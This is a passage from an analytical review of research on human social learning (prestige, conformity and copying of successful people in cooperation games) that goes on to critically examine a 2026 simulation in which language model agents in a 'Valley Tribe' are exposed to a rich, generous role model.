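The percentages are converted from the published estimates. Players clearly preferred the specialist, but when they had no better information, they used prestige from an unrelated topic. This was reasonable because people who did well on one topic tended to do well on the others.

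Players may even have trusted specialists too much. For geography and languages, a player's overall score in the first part of the quiz predicted later answers at least as well as their score on that topic, since the overall score drew on four times as many questions. Brand and colleagues suggest that people rely on intuition about which fields go together. They compare this to someone unfamiliar with science asking a biologist about physics because biologists and physicists seem to be the same kind of expert.

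Chudek and colleagues found a similar pattern in children, who copied an adult's choice of object but not of food if the adult had attracted attention while handling objects. If the attention had come during a food task, they copied the choice of food but not of object. In volunteer groups in Cornwall, such as chess and rowing clubs, members chose someone to answer a bonus quiz round for the whole group, and they picked the person with the highest quiz score over the person they respected most. These results favour Jiménez and Mesoudi's view that influence is strongest in the field where someone earned it. Influence could still spread to other fields when a learner has no expert to turn to or cannot tell one field from another.

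### When following the majority counts as conformity

Conformist transmission requires people to adopt the majority's behaviour with a probability greater than the majority's share of the group, so people can follow the majority most of the time without conforming in this sense. For example, if 70 per cent of a village's archers use three feathers on their arrows and each newcomer has a 65 per cent chance of doing the same, most newcomers will use three feathers, but the share of archers who do so will fall as newcomers join.

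*Conformists and Mavericks* (Efferson, Lalive and colleagues, 2007) shows that the best-known experiments on conformity do not meet this test. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of several lines matched another in length, after between one and fifteen of his assistants had all given the same wrong answer. More people gave the wrong answer when they faced a larger group of assistants than just one or two. But the share of people who gave it was always smaller than the assistants' share of the group.

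That does not show that Asch's participants were avoiding the majority either. They could see that the group was wrong, so their answers reflect both the group's influence and the evidence against it. Asch compared their errors with the number people make when alone, which is close to zero. This was the right comparison for showing that groups affect people's answers, but to find out whether a majority will grow, a researcher has to compare the chance of adopting a variant with the share of the group that already holds it.

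The spread of a practice through a whole group is not enough to show whether individuals conform. Conformity produces an S-shaped relationship between how common a variant is and how likely people are to adopt it, so such a curve might be taken as evidence of conformity. But simulations in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* produced S-shaped curves without any individual conformity. In one case everyone copied from the same small subset of the population, and in another people liked one variant less. Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018) defend the curves as evidence in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*. By controlling what each person sees, an experimenter can determine more directly whether people conform.

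Efferson and colleagues had 70 students in Zurich choose repeatedly between a red and a blue technology, one of which paid more on average. Thirty, divided into groups of five, learned on their own and saw what they earned after each choice. The other 40 saw only how many people in one of these groups had chosen each colour, and did not learn their own earnings until the end, so the choices they saw were their only reason to prefer either colour. Following the majority was also a good idea, because the share of individual learners who chose the better colour rose by about 30 percentage points over each block of 25 rounds.

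Afterwards, 28 of the 40 said they had tended to follow the majority, and their choices confirmed it. The fitted model gives these students about a 75 per cent chance of choosing red when three of the five individual learners had chosen it, and about an 88 per cent chance when four had. Both figures are higher than the share of individual learners who chose red (60 and 80 per cent), so these students were conforming in the strict sense. The other 12 hardly responded to the numbers, although this cost them money.

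Strict conformity becomes rarer when people have some information of their own. In one of their experiments, Morgan and colleagues asked 57 people whether two pictures showed the same shape from different angles. The participants answered, said how confident they were, saw the answers of up to 12 others, and answered again. They switched disproportionately often only when they had little confidence in their first answer and many people disagreed with it, and even then only when the majority against them was well over half. Morgan and colleagues separated the effect of the other people's answers from that of the first answer, and found that the response to the others was conformist by itself, but that a participant's own judgement was often strong enough to hide it.

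The number of options matters too. If shirts in a town come in two colours, half the people will wear black by chance, but if they come in six, half the people wearing black is a strong sign that black is worth choosing. Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich (2016), in *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission*, tested this reasoning with 74 people in Vancouver, who had to find the longest of between two and six lines. After seeing the others' answers, just over 10 per cent of participants changed their choice when there were two lines, and almost 30 per cent when there were six. With two lines, a person had an even chance of adopting an answer only if 75 per cent of the others had given it. With six lines, 35 per cent was enough.

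Muthukrishna and colleagues report that 97 per cent of participants showed conformist transmission in this experiment. In a second one, with only two lines, the figure was between 85 and 91 per cent, depending on the method of calculation. These figures are not directly comparable with the 28 out of 40, because they use a different measure. The researchers classified each person by how steeply the chance of adopting an answer rose with its popularity, and assumed that the curve was centred on the share an answer would get by chance. The pooled results suggest that the centre was higher. With two lines, someone who saw 80 per cent of the others choose an answer had only a 59 per cent chance of adopting it, which is a strong response to the majority but not enough to make it grow. With six lines, the same majority produced a chance of over 99 per cent.

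Most people can conform in the strict sense, and they do so when they know little, see many people agree and have several options. Experimenters will find much less of this conformity if they offer two options to people who can already guess the answer.

### Similarity against success

Researchers know less about how people weigh similarity against success. The clearest field evidence comes from *On the nature of cultural transmission networks* (Henrich and Broesch, 2011), which studied whom Fijian villagers preferred to learn from about fishing, growing yams and using medicinal plants. Villagers favoured people whom others regarded as successful or knowledgeable in the activity. They were also more likely to favour someone thought successful in one of the other activities, which suggests that prestige carries over between fields. Sex, age and how near people lived to each other also affected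 whom they preferred.

We would expect this pattern if people start with success and then consider who is suitable and easy to reach. But the pattern does not cleanly separate the cues. A boy who names an older man from the next house may be choosing him because he is experienced, male or nearby. In addition, the measure of success was reputation, which prestige can raise.

*Epistemic Spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) tested whom people consult when the person similar to them is less skilled. Participants learned several other people's political opinions and how well those people sorted geometric shapes. They then chose whom to ask for advice on the sorting task, with money at stake. They tended to ask people who shared their politics, even when the evidence showed that someone with different politics was better at the task. They also wrongly believed that the like-minded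 people were the better sorters.

In this case similarity had the stronger influence because it distorted participants' view of who was successful. It probably helped that they had to judge skill from a series of separate answers, with no overall score displayed. In a pilot for the first quiz by Brand and colleagues, players could choose to see other players' favourite hobbies or how often each had been copied, and they chose hobbies just as often. They may also have wanted to copy people like themselves, although some hobbies did go with better scores and few players copied at all.

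Similarity can also be a sensible cue, because a majority that faces a different problem from yours can mislead you. Bellamy, McKay and colleagues (2022), in *What is the extent of a frequency-dependent social learning strategy space?*, told participants what a group had chosen and whether its members had learned in a similar or a different environment. Participants adjusted to this information and did especially well when they could conform to people who were reliably similar to them. *The evolution of similarity-biased social learning* (2025) gives a further, theoretical reason not to look at payoffs alone. In its simulations, copying by payoff could trap the slower-changing of two groups in behaviour that suited it badly.

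### Which cue wins, and for whom

In skill and judgement tasks, people usually copy those who are visibly successful. They turn to prestige when they can't see scores or must pay to see them, and to the majority when the options seem to have similar payoffs or they have little information of their own. When success is hard to judge, they can favour people similar to themselves over more successful ones. *Social learning strategies and cooperative behaviour* also found more evidence of payoff bias than of prestige bias or conformity in a cooperation game, though the effect was small.

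This order may depend on how clear the cause of success is in the laboratory. In the farming game, a high yield came only from the crop. McElreath and colleagues suggest that payoff bias could lose much of its advantage when learners can't tell which behaviour produced the success, as the girl in the village can't tell which of the hunter's habits matter. The experiments also concern quick decisions, such as whether to take a stranger's answer to a quiz question, which are very different from the years of deference and close contact that Henrich and Gil-White had in mind. Jang and Redhead (2025), in *Transmission networks of long-term and short-term knowledge in a foraging society*, distinguish learning that takes time and effort, such as acquiring a skill, from short-term learning, such as finding out where food is. They note that researchers have rarely asked whether the two work in the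 same way.

People also differ greatly, above all in whether they copy at all, and an average order of preference does not show this. In the first quiz, players took someone else's answer on only 9 to 15 per cent of the later questions. Of the 225 people who finished, 68 never copied anyone, 19 copied on more than half the questions, and one copied on 96 of the 100. Partly as a result, groups that could see scores or reliable prestige did not do clearly better than groups that could see neither. The top three scorers in the experiment were in the groups without useful information about others, so hardly anyone copied them.

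When Efferson and colleagues estimated each student's response to the majority separately, the estimates spread along a continuous range rather than dividing the students cleanly into conformists and independent types. Morgan and colleagues found the same. Formal models that give everyone in a group the same strength of conformity therefore omit this variation between people, and a group with a few heavy copiers may behave differently from one in which everybody copies a little.

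Some of the variation is cultural. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* (Mesoudi, Chang and colleagues, 2015) gave the arrowhead task to students in Britain, Hong Kong and mainland China, and to Chinese immigrants studying in Britain. Over three seasons of 30 hunts, players could see the results of five people who had learned only on their own, and could copy any of them. Students in mainland China copied more than British students, while those in Hong Kong and the immigrants behaved much like the British. In Vancouver, Muthukrishna and colleagues found no difference between participants of East Asian and European descent, which is consistent with people picking up the habits of where they live.

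Intelligence had a small effect in the Vancouver study. People with higher IQ scores changed their answers less often after seeing what others had chosen. Yet the conformist bias was strongest among people with either low or high scores. The high scorers may have known when a majority was worth following. Prestige, personality and a habit of following rules predicted little. IQ, self-rated prestige, ethnic background, age and sex together accounted for only about 9 per cent of the differences in how often people changed their answers.

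## Do people take over values from successful people, or only skills?

Most experiments on success and prestige test whether people copy an arrowhead, a crop or a quiz answer. The claim about language model agents is about values, such as whether agents come to favour sharing over robbery because a successful agent does. Copying a better arrowhead brings a learner more meat, but copying a more generous attitude may leave her with less, and she can't use a score to check whether the attitude is right. People could therefore readily copy the skills of the successful and still keep their own values.

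The closest human evidence comes from games in which helping the group lowers a player's own earnings, and from tests of whether opinions or stories spread further when they come from a prestigious source.

### Why copying the top earner spreads free riding

Suppose five villagers have 10 coins each and can pay them into a fund for a fish trap. The trap returns two coins for every coin invested, and all five share the return equally, including anyone who paid nothing. If everyone pays, each ends up with 20 coins. If nobody pays, each keeps 10. If four pay, their 40 coins return 80, so each contributor ends up with 16 coins and the free rider with 26, because he also kept his own 10.

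A contributor who copies him does better at first. She saves 10 coins and loses only 4 from her share of the return, so she goes from 16 to 22. The three remaining contributors drop to 12, and the original free rider drops to 22. He is still one of the two richest in the group, so the others have the same reason to copy him. Once everyone copies him, each has 10 coins, half of what they had when everyone contributed.

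Economists call this a public goods game. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *When groups attract*, write the payoffs in a group of *g* players, *n* of whom contribute one unit each, as

contributor: rn/g − 1  free rider: rn/g

where *r* is the number by which the fund multiplies contributions, greater than 1 but less than *g*. The free rider is ahead by exactly 1, however many people contribute. In the equation for success bias, the payoff difference for contributing is therefore negative at every share, and within a single group success bias alone drives contributing out.

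### What people do when they can see who earns most

van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015), in *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, tested this with 200 people in Groningen, mostly students. They played several games in groups of five, for 20 rounds each. Before each choice they could pay to see up to four pieces of information about the previous round, where a piece was one person's choice or one person's earnings. Almost 87 per cent of requests took one of two forms: the choices of all four other players, or the choices and earnings of two of them. Of the 145 people who asked for information in every social game, 69 consistently preferred to see choices and 23 consistently preferred to see success.

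A month later, the researchers sorted 160 of the participants into 16 groups that looked at choices, eight that looked at success and eight that were mixed. In the game where one option helped the group at the player's own expense, the groups that looked at success cooperated less (P = 0.013) and earned less. The two kinds of learner had cooperated about equally in the first round (35 and 36 per cent), before they could see what anyone else had done, and the difference emerged as they learned from each other. Players tended to switch when they saw that the opposite choice had earned others more, and that choice was usually the selfish one.

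Conformity can't explain why the other groups did better. Cooperators were a minority at the start, and full-strength conformity would have cut their share from 36 to about 30 per cent in one round. Players who had just been selfish switched to cooperation 35 per cent of the time if they then looked at the others' choices, however many cooperators they saw, but only 16 per cent of the time if they looked at nothing. Perhaps seeing other people's choices without their earnings made players think of the group, or perhaps the players who asked to see them were already more willing to try cooperating again. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because participants chose what to look at.

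In *Social learning and the demise of costly cooperation in humans* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2017), the experimenters controlled what players saw. Players could contribute 0 to 20 units each round. Information about others never raised contributions and usually lowered them. By the last round, the median contribution was below 3 units in every treatment that supplied information, and it was zero in five of the eight treatments designed to test social learning. Contributions were lowest when players could see the behavior of successful individuals. Each of these eight treatments had only 24 players, but the pattern across them is consistent.

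People can also come to free ride without copying anyone. In most of these games, players see both their own earnings and other people's decisions, so contributions might fall because generous players are disappointed in the others, or because everyone gradually learns which choices earn the most. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated the two kinds of information in a game with 616 people. They attribute the decline to players learning from their own earnings.

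A player who stops contributing in these experiments may have learned how to do well in an unfamiliar game, which is closer to a skill than a value. The options in the Groningen experiment were named after crops in the first session and invented companies in the second, so players could choose the selfish option without endorsing selfishness. None of these studies tested whether players who copied a free rider came to think free riding was right.

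Copying successful people does not always reduce cooperation. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (2020), players on a network were more likely to take up a neighbour's choice when they could see that the neighbour had earned more, but overall cooperation was no different from that in a network without this information. Molleman and Gaechter (2018), in *Societal background influences social learning in cooperative decision making*, found that Chinese participants tended to learn from payoffs and British participants from the majority, although earlier work had linked collectivist values with conformity.

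Outside the laboratory, cooperation can also fail for reasons that have little to do with people learning what benefits them. In *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026) followed borrowers in Sierra Leone for five years. The borrowers took loans in groups, and if a group failed to repay in full, every member lost access to future credit. Sabin and colleagues attribute much of the long-term decline in cooperation to departures from rational behaviour, rather than to borrowers getting better at pursuing their own interests.

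### The richest firm and the exemplary firm

Learners who care about success still have to decide what counts as success. Suppose three firms sell fish and have no costs, and the price of a boatload is 12 coins minus the total number of boatloads sold. If each firm sells two boatloads, the price is 6 and each earns 12. If one firm sells three instead, the price falls to 5, so that firm earns 15 and the others earn 10 each. If the others copy it, all three sell three boatloads at a price of 3 and earn 9 each.

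As long as the price is above zero, the firm that sells the most earns the most. Firms that copy the top earner therefore keep raising their sales until each sells four boatloads and the price is zero. But a firm could instead copy the one whose behaviour would earn every firm the most if they all adopted it. This exemplary firm is the one that sells two boatloads, even when it earns less than its rivals. Firms that follow it return to earning 12 coins each, but their customers pay more for less fish.

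Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002), in *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment*, had people run firms in markets of three. They gave different markets different information, expecting each kind to encourage a different rule: copy the most profitable firm, follow the exemplary firm (the one whose behaviour would benefit everyone if all firms copied it), or predict what rivals will do and respond to that. In theory, the first rule leads to fierce competition, the second to collusion, and the third to an outcome in between. The results largely matched these predictions. The information people have about a successful person may therefore affect whether they copy behaviour that beats others or behaviour that would benefit everyone.

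Nikiforakis tested the same idea in public goods games in which players could punish each other. Players cooperated less when they saw their peers' earnings than when they saw their peers' contributions, even though the incentives were identical.

People who have made each other poor by copying the winner may eventually try something else. Experiments on markets like these usually last around 50 periods, but Friedman, Huck and colleagues ran one for 1,200. Their firms competed fiercely for the first 50 periods, as in earlier studies, but this seemingly stable behaviour was temporary. The firms later cut their output and moved towards collusion.

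### When copying success spreads cooperation

In the fish trap example, a fine can reverse the result. If the villagers fine the free rider 15 coins, he is left with 11 while the contributors have 16. The richest people are now contributors, so learners who copy them will contribute. Fining people takes effort, but Henrich and Boyd showed in 2001 that a very small amount of conformity can keep punishment common once nearly everyone cooperates.

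Experiments support the first part of this argument, that punishment works because it changes which behavior is most profitable. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* argues that people initially respond to disapproval because it often signals trouble ahead, but stop when no trouble comes. It also cites an analysis of 237 public goods games in which contributions fell faster when players could more easily learn that free riding earned the most.

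People can also pass a norm of punishment on to newcomers. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, had successive groups of ten students play a public goods game for ten rounds each. Punishing free riders cost the punishers something and worked better when more of them joined in. In one experiment, each group left written advice, which the experimenters read aloud to the next group. In another, some members stayed on to play with the newcomers. Later groups coordinated their punishment better than earlier ones. Players learned partly from what earlier players told them, as people usually learn norms, and not just from a table of earnings.

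Copying between groups can also favour cooperation. *Group beneficial norms can spread rapidly in a structured population* (Boyd and Richerson, 2002) models neighbouring groups with different norms, each of which is stable once it is common. If one village fines free riders and its neighbour doesn't, people in the first village are better off. Neighbours who see this copy them, and the norm can spread from village to village without any village conquering or replacing another. The argument depends on the norm being stable within the village that already has it. Without the fines, the richest person in the cooperative village would be a free rider, and that is who the neighbours would copy.

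Wang and colleagues make precise the difference between copying a member of the most successful group and copying the most successful individual. Suppose one village has four contributors and a free rider, and its members average 18 coins. Another has one contributor, with 4 coins, and four free riders, with 14 each, for an average of 12. A learner who picks the richer village and copies a random member has an 80 per cent chance of copying a contributor, whereas a learner who picks the richest individual copies that village's free rider, who has 26 coins.

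Wang and colleagues modelled people who belong to several overlapping groups and occasionally change their behaviour at random. They calculated how large the multiplier *r* must be, relative to group size, for contributors to outnumber free riders in the long run. Across five networks of political collaboration, the average threshold was 0.10 when people copied random members of successful groups, 0.85 when they chose a successful group and then a successful individual within it, and 1.21 when they copied successful individuals. The ratio in the fish trap game is 0.4, so only copying random members of successful groups would favour contributors there. When the ratio is above 1, each contribution returns more to the contributor than they put in, so on these networks copying successful individuals favoured cooperation only when private and common interest no longer conflicted. These thresholds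 apply when payoffs only weakly influence whom people copy.

Some researchers doubt that people would follow a majority or a prestigious leader into behaviour that leaves them much worse off. The review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (2020) argues that people who copied others with so little concern for their own payoffs would probably lose out to more selective learners. *Evolution of conditional cooperation in public good games* (2020) assumes that people care whether someone earned their wealth by socially approved means. In its model, learners weigh a person's prestige as well as their success, so a rich thief would attract fewer imitators than an equally rich trader. If people choose this way, their existing values partly determine whom they copy, and followers may resemble the person they copy because they already shared that person's values.

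### Prestige, opinions and stories

The games say little about prestige without payoffs. For that, researchers have attached the same opinions or stories to more and less prestigious sources.

*Did Einstein really say that?* (Acerbi and Tehrani, 2018) asked people to choose between quotations attributed to famous or unknown authors. The famous names made no difference to people's choices. In further experiments, telling participants that certain quotations had been popular with earlier participants had at most a limited effect. People mostly preferred the same quotations whatever the label. Einstein's name may help the many sayings falsely credited to him spread, but people may also attach his name to sayings they already like.

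In *Prestige does not affect the cultural transmission of novel controversial arguments in an online transmission chain experiment* (2020), Jiménez and Mesoudi studied memory instead of preference. They arranged 192 British participants in chains of four. The first person in each chain read one argument for replacing school textbooks with tablets and one against, then wrote down what they remembered for the next person to read. The arguments' sources varied in prestige and in whether their expertise was relevant to the topic. Neither had a reliable effect on how well the arguments were preserved along the chain. The researchers chose an issue on which most people would have no strong view, which should have made prestige more likely to have an effect.

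In Berl and colleagues' *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* (2021), participants listened to creation stories told in a high-prestige or a low-prestige regional accent. They remembered more of the stories told in the prestigious accent, but several features of the stories affected recall more, including negative emotion and information about social relations or survival. Prestige seemed to help most where a passage had none of these features. This fits the finding from the quizzes that people fall back on prestige when they have no better guide.

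These experiments used weak forms of prestige. They relied on first-order cues (a name, a job description and an accent), and participants never saw a crowd defer to anyone. Participants also spent only a few minutes with a stranger's words, so a real mentor might well have more influence. But prestige made little difference even to whether people remembered an argument or liked a quotation, and both are much easier than changing one's values.

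Chudek and Henrich give a reason to expect deeper influence in ordinary life. They propose that people have evolved a "norm-psychology", a set of adaptations for working out, remembering, following and enforcing local norms. A child with these adaptations who watches a respected hunter divide a deer would learn how one ought to divide deer, as well as how he did it. But a disposition to learn norms need not favour prestigious people. The child might learn the same rule from her aunt, or from seeing what happens to people who break it.

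### Acts that make professed values credible

A successful hunter can gain by praising generosity without being generous, because he receives a share of what others give away. Henrich (2009) argues in *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation and religion* that learners need some protection against this manipulation, so they should give more weight to a professed belief when the person does things that would be too great a sacrifice for someone who didn't hold it. He calls such acts credibility-enhancing displays.

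If the hunter says that sharing is right and gives away half his meat in a hungry week, the girl learning from him has much better evidence that he means it than if he gave away the same amount when he had more than he could eat. The strength of the evidence depends on how much someone who secretly disagreed would lose by giving the same gift, so a large gift isn't always convincing.

A hunter who gives meat away has less, so a learner who looks only at wealth has less reason to copy him, but the gift also makes his stated belief more convincing. Henrich's mathematical model shows that a belief can persist together with a practice that leaves people worse off if the practice makes the belief persuasive enough to outweigh the loss. This could help explain why admired religious figures so often fast or give up their property.

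In experiments that Henrich cites as evidence, children who saw an adult give away winnings gave more of their own, while preaching about generosity had little effect. *Religious actions speak louder than words* (Lanman and Buhrmester, 2017) found that people who reported seeing more religious commitment in their caregivers' actions while growing up were more likely to believe in God. That result relies on adults' memories of childhood, and believers may recall more such actions, so the experiments with children are stronger evidence. The experiments suggest that successful people influence others' behavior more by visibly giving something up for a value than by merely stating it.

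### What to predict about values

As the equation for success bias implies, which way copying moves people's values depends on what earns success and on whose success they can see. If villagers see only one rich hunter, and he shares his meat, they may take up sharing along with his other habits. If they also see a stingy neighbour who brings home just as much and keeps it all, those who copy the top earner should move away from sharing. A fine on stinginess, or a comparison with a poorer village where nobody shares, could turn them back towards sharing.

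The size of the change is harder to predict and may well be small. *Social learning and cooperative behaviour* (Watson, 2022) found across several studies that every kind of social learning, even payoff bias, had a small effect on cooperation compared with other influences. A large shift in people's values after they meet a successful person would therefore be a reason to check what else had changed, such as the payoffs or the instructions.

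## What happened when language model agents were given a successful role model?

Liao and colleagues built a simulated village with a single rich exemplar who was generous to the others. Their study appeared in March 2026 and ran mainly on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since superseded. They report that followers' values moved quickly towards the exemplar's. In their data, the movement was large but covered only about a third of the distance to his values, and it did not always make the followers more alike.

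### A valley with one rich elder

Seven followers live in a "Valley Tribe" for 30 simulated days. Each starts with 24 health points, the simulation's measure of survival, and 8 points counts as critically low. The role model, Elder Yuri, starts with 396 out of 400.

A paragraph in each follower's instructions sets its moral type. A universally moral agent cares about everyone, a reciprocal one about those who treat it fairly, and a kin-focused one about its family. Liao and colleagues group these three types as prosocial. The selfish type wants only to live long and have many children. It does not intend to help those children, and it is willing to lie, steal and fight.

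Each day has five steps. An agent first makes a plan, then takes one action, such as gathering food, sharing it, forming an alliance, over-exploiting the valley's resources or robbing someone. Next it reads the "Tribe Daily", a digest of the day's events sent to everyone, and then rates Yuri from 1 to 10. Finally, it reflects on the day, compares its conduct with his, and proposes changes to its beliefs, which the software stores as numbers.

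Some of these beliefs are about how likely an action is to succeed, and others are about how much the agent values it, from −1 to +1. The SVO score uses only the values, adding those for cooperation and sharing and subtracting those for exploitation and robbery. A follower starts with values of 0.4, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7, in that order, so its score is 0.7 − 1.4 = −0.7. Yuri's values are 0.9, 0.8, −0.9 and −1.0, which give a score of 1.7 + 1.9 = 3.6. Liao and colleagues publish the starting values but not these two scores.

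### What changed when Yuri was generous and rich

In the first game, Yuri cooperated throughout. Selfish followers' average score rose from −0.16 over the first five days to 0.88 over the last five, while prosocial followers' average rose from 0.26 to 0.90. Most of the rise came in the first ten days, as the theory predicts when everyone watches a single role model.

Individual learning could produce the same rise in scores. Liao and colleagues also ran the valley without an exemplar and report that scores then rose very little, especially among selfish followers. They present this result in charts but don't give the averages that would show how large the difference was.

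The followers' written reasons changed too. On the first day, a selfish follower praised Yuri's alliances as the work of "a strong strategic mind" and said they fitted its own goal of getting resources. By day 17, another selfish follower wrote that it strongly agreed with Yuri's philosophy. That follower's score rose from −0.65 to 1.55 by day 29.

The evidence from behaviour is more mixed. Exploitation and robbery together fell by about 65 per cent between the start and the end of the game, and alliances became common. But although selfish followers came to rate cooperation more highly, they shared almost no food, and they kept exploiting the valley much more than prosocial followers, who hardly did so at all. A selfish agent can still find an alliance useful, whereas sharing food means giving some up.

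### What changed when he failed

Liao and colleagues then ran ablations, removing parts of the setup one at a time to see what the effect depended on. Their text and their results table number these conditions differently, so relying on the table's labels would match results to the wrong conditions. The table below instead matches their rows to the conditions in the text by comparing values. Each entry gives the average for days 1–5, followed by the average for days 26–30.

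| Condition | Selfish followers | Prosocial followers | Published row label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuri succeeds | −0.16 to 0.88 | 0.26 to 0.90 | Game 1 |
| Yuri's cooperation fails | −0.65 to −0.60 | −0.62 to 0.73 | Ablation 2 |
| His success is unattainable | −0.61 to −0.06 | −0.62 to 0.68 | Ablation 3 |
| No reflection step | −0.71 to −0.21 | −0.59 to 0.63 | Ablation 1 |

Selfish followers hardly changed when Yuri's cooperation failed, which is the study's best evidence that success mattered. The evidence has a serious weakness, however, because Liao and colleagues say they made Yuri's cooperative actions fail but do not say whether the followers' own alliances also failed. If the alliances did fail, a selfish follower could have learned from its own experience, rather than Yuri's, that cooperation was useless.

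Prosocial followers' scores rose a lot even when Yuri failed, from −0.62 to 0.73, so his success can't be the main reason for the rise. The followers may have admired his principles regardless of what he achieved, or their instructions to be fair and caring may have raised their scores over time. On day 1 of the first game, one of them wrote that Yuri exemplified values that matched its own.

The starting levels also differ between conditions. In all three ablations, both groups averaged between about −0.6 and −0.7 in the first five days, close to the followers' initial −0.7. In the original game, prosocial followers had already reached 0.26 by then. Measured from −0.7, prosocial followers rose by 1.60 points with a successful exemplar and 1.43 with a failing one, while selfish followers rose by 1.58 and 0.10 respectively. Either Yuri's success had a large effect within a few days, or the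 ablation runs differed from the original in some other way.

In the unattainable condition, Yuri was as successful as before, but followers learned that he had unique abilities and that they couldn't repeat his success. Selfish followers' scores then rose by 0.55, about half as much as in the original game. The smaller rise would make sense for a learner who considers whether a method will work for her. The girl in the village, for example, has little reason to copy a hunter whose technique depends on exceptional strength. But telling an agent that it can't repeat someone's success is close to telling it not to try, which could also explain the smaller rise.

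The condition without reflection was meant to test whether followers internalise an exemplar's values by thinking about him. Selfish followers' scores rose by 0.50, again about half as much. However, reflection is also the step in which agents propose changes to the beliefs that make up the score, so removing it should have stopped the score from changing at all, whether or not the agents felt inspired. Prosocial followers' scores still rose by 1.22 points, and Liao and colleagues do not explain how.

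An appendix describes a more informative test, in which a new exemplar, "Strategist Khan", succeeds by behaving as Yuri does but gives coldly practical reasons. Followers reportedly learned to form alliances, but the value they placed on cooperation barely rose. One wrote, "Khan's strategy works, but I don't respect his methods." If this result held up, it would show that agents can copy a successful exemplar's behaviour without adopting his values. But Liao and colleagues give no figures for it, and the main text includes the no-reflection condition instead.

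### A betrayal, a rival and a prophecy

The second game begins like the first. On day 15, the software rewrites Yuri's beliefs and goals so that he exploits the valley and robs people, and an announcement tells the tribe that he now thinks cooperation is foolish. His new values give a score of −3.25. Scores in both groups of followers fell sharply. Prosocial followers stayed above zero, so they did not simply copy his change from generous to selfish, while selfish followers dropped below zero and began to exploit more. The followers' original instructions thus strongly affected how they reacted. Liao and colleagues give inconsistent accounts of what happened next to the selfish followers, whose scores decline continuously in the main text but slowly recover towards zero in the appendix.

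In the third game, Yuri has a rival, Warlord Korg, who starts with 380 health points and whose values score −2.8. Followers decide for themselves whom to trust. The two exemplars are almost equally rich but hold opposite values, so success is no longer associated with one set of values, and the theory predicts that Yuri will have less influence. Both groups did end up with lower scores than in the first game. However, Korg's presence may also have made the valley more dangerous, which would give even followers who ignored his views a reason to cooperate less.

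The study also gives conflicting accounts of this game. The main text describes a general loss of cooperation "instead of fracturing the community into opposing moral poles", while an appendix describes agents who "polarized into stable moral factions" and drifted further apart. The appendix's account would support a group-identity explanation much better.

The fourth game has no built-in role model. One follower, picked at random, becomes the "Chosen One", and the others hear a prophecy that it "will lead us to prosperity". Liao and colleagues say that the chosen agent receives no special instructions, but their setup gives it a note, written as if by the agent to itself, saying that people look up to it and that it feels "a strange responsibility". When the chosen agent was reciprocal, its average rating rose from about 7 out of 10 on the first day to more than 9.5 by the end. Selfish agents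 who were chosen did not show the same steady rise.

Followers' values changed in this game too. One selfish follower went from −0.6 to +3.2, nearly as high as Yuri's starting score, but this was exceptional. In the two sets of runs for which Liao and colleagues give averages, selfish followers ended at 0.46 and 0.40, about half the level they reached with Yuri.

### Did the followers converge?

Selfish followers in the first game started at −0.7, which was 4.3 points below Yuri's 3.6. They rose by 1.58 points, closing about 37 per cent of the gap. This is a substantial change, but it left them much closer to neutral than to his score.

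Whether the selfish and prosocial followers grew more like each other depended on the model. Liao and colleagues repeated the game with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and with MiniMax-M2.5. The gaps and percentages below are calculated here from their published group averages, assuming that Yuri stayed at 3.6 and that followers began at −0.7 on every model.

| Model | Gap between groups, days 1–5 | Gap, days 26–30 | Distance to Yuri covered by selfish followers |
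|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.02 | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.58 | 22% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.90 | 1.07 | 25% |

Agents moved towards the exemplar with all three models, as Liao and colleagues emphasise, but the gap between the two groups nearly vanished only with GPT-4o. It narrowed a little with Gemini and widened with MiniMax. With those two models, selfish followers also lost some of their gains. Their average fell from a peak of 0.58 to a final 0.36 with MiniMax, and from 0.45 to 0.24 with Gemini.

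Even with GPT-4o, the followers may not have become more alike overall. The prosocial group's average met the selfish group's, but prosocial followers became less alike, and their standard deviation rose from 0.14 to 0.36. Among selfish followers, it was 0.19 at the start and 0.20 at the end. If the two groups were about the same size, the standard deviation across all followers went from roughly 0.27 to 0.29. The study's best-known result is then a shift towards the exemplar, but not value convergence in the strict sense.

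The followers' starting beliefs are also somewhat unclear. The table of initial beliefs lists one set of values for all of them. If every follower began with those values, they agreed completely at first, and the gap of 0.42 developed during the first five days.

The number of followers made almost no difference. Selfish followers ended at 0.87 in groups of 12 and 0.86 in groups of 17, compared with 0.88 in the original groups of 7. We would expect this if each follower responds to Yuri directly, because adding followers doesn't change what each one sees of him.

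Changes in wording are a greater concern. Liao and colleagues report negligible differences among three versions of the instructions, and they give results for two, both from the Chosen One game. The gap between prosocial and selfish followers shrank from 0.56 to 0.21 in one version and grew from 0.25 to 0.35 in the other. With three runs per experiment, this difference could easily be chance, but it could also mean that convergence depends on the wording.

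Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, show how large such effects can be. They had pairs of agents play ten rounds of a game in which each gains by cheating the other, and described the same strategic persona to them in different formats. With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with a plain description and 23.0 per cent with a more elaborate one. The largest difference between formats was 36 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and under 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Each condition had 30 runs. Liao and colleagues' three runs and two wordings are too few to show that their results are robust, though this study doesn't prove them fragile, because its game is not the Valley Tribe.

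### How much the design decided in advance

Much of the theory of prestige is about how people work out whom to watch. In the Valley Tribe, Liao and colleagues made that choice for the followers. They set followers up to see Yuri as an important point of reference, had them rate him every day, and asked them to compare their own conduct with his. The first game therefore tests what agents do once they are paying attention to a role model. It can't show whether they would have chosen him because he was successful.

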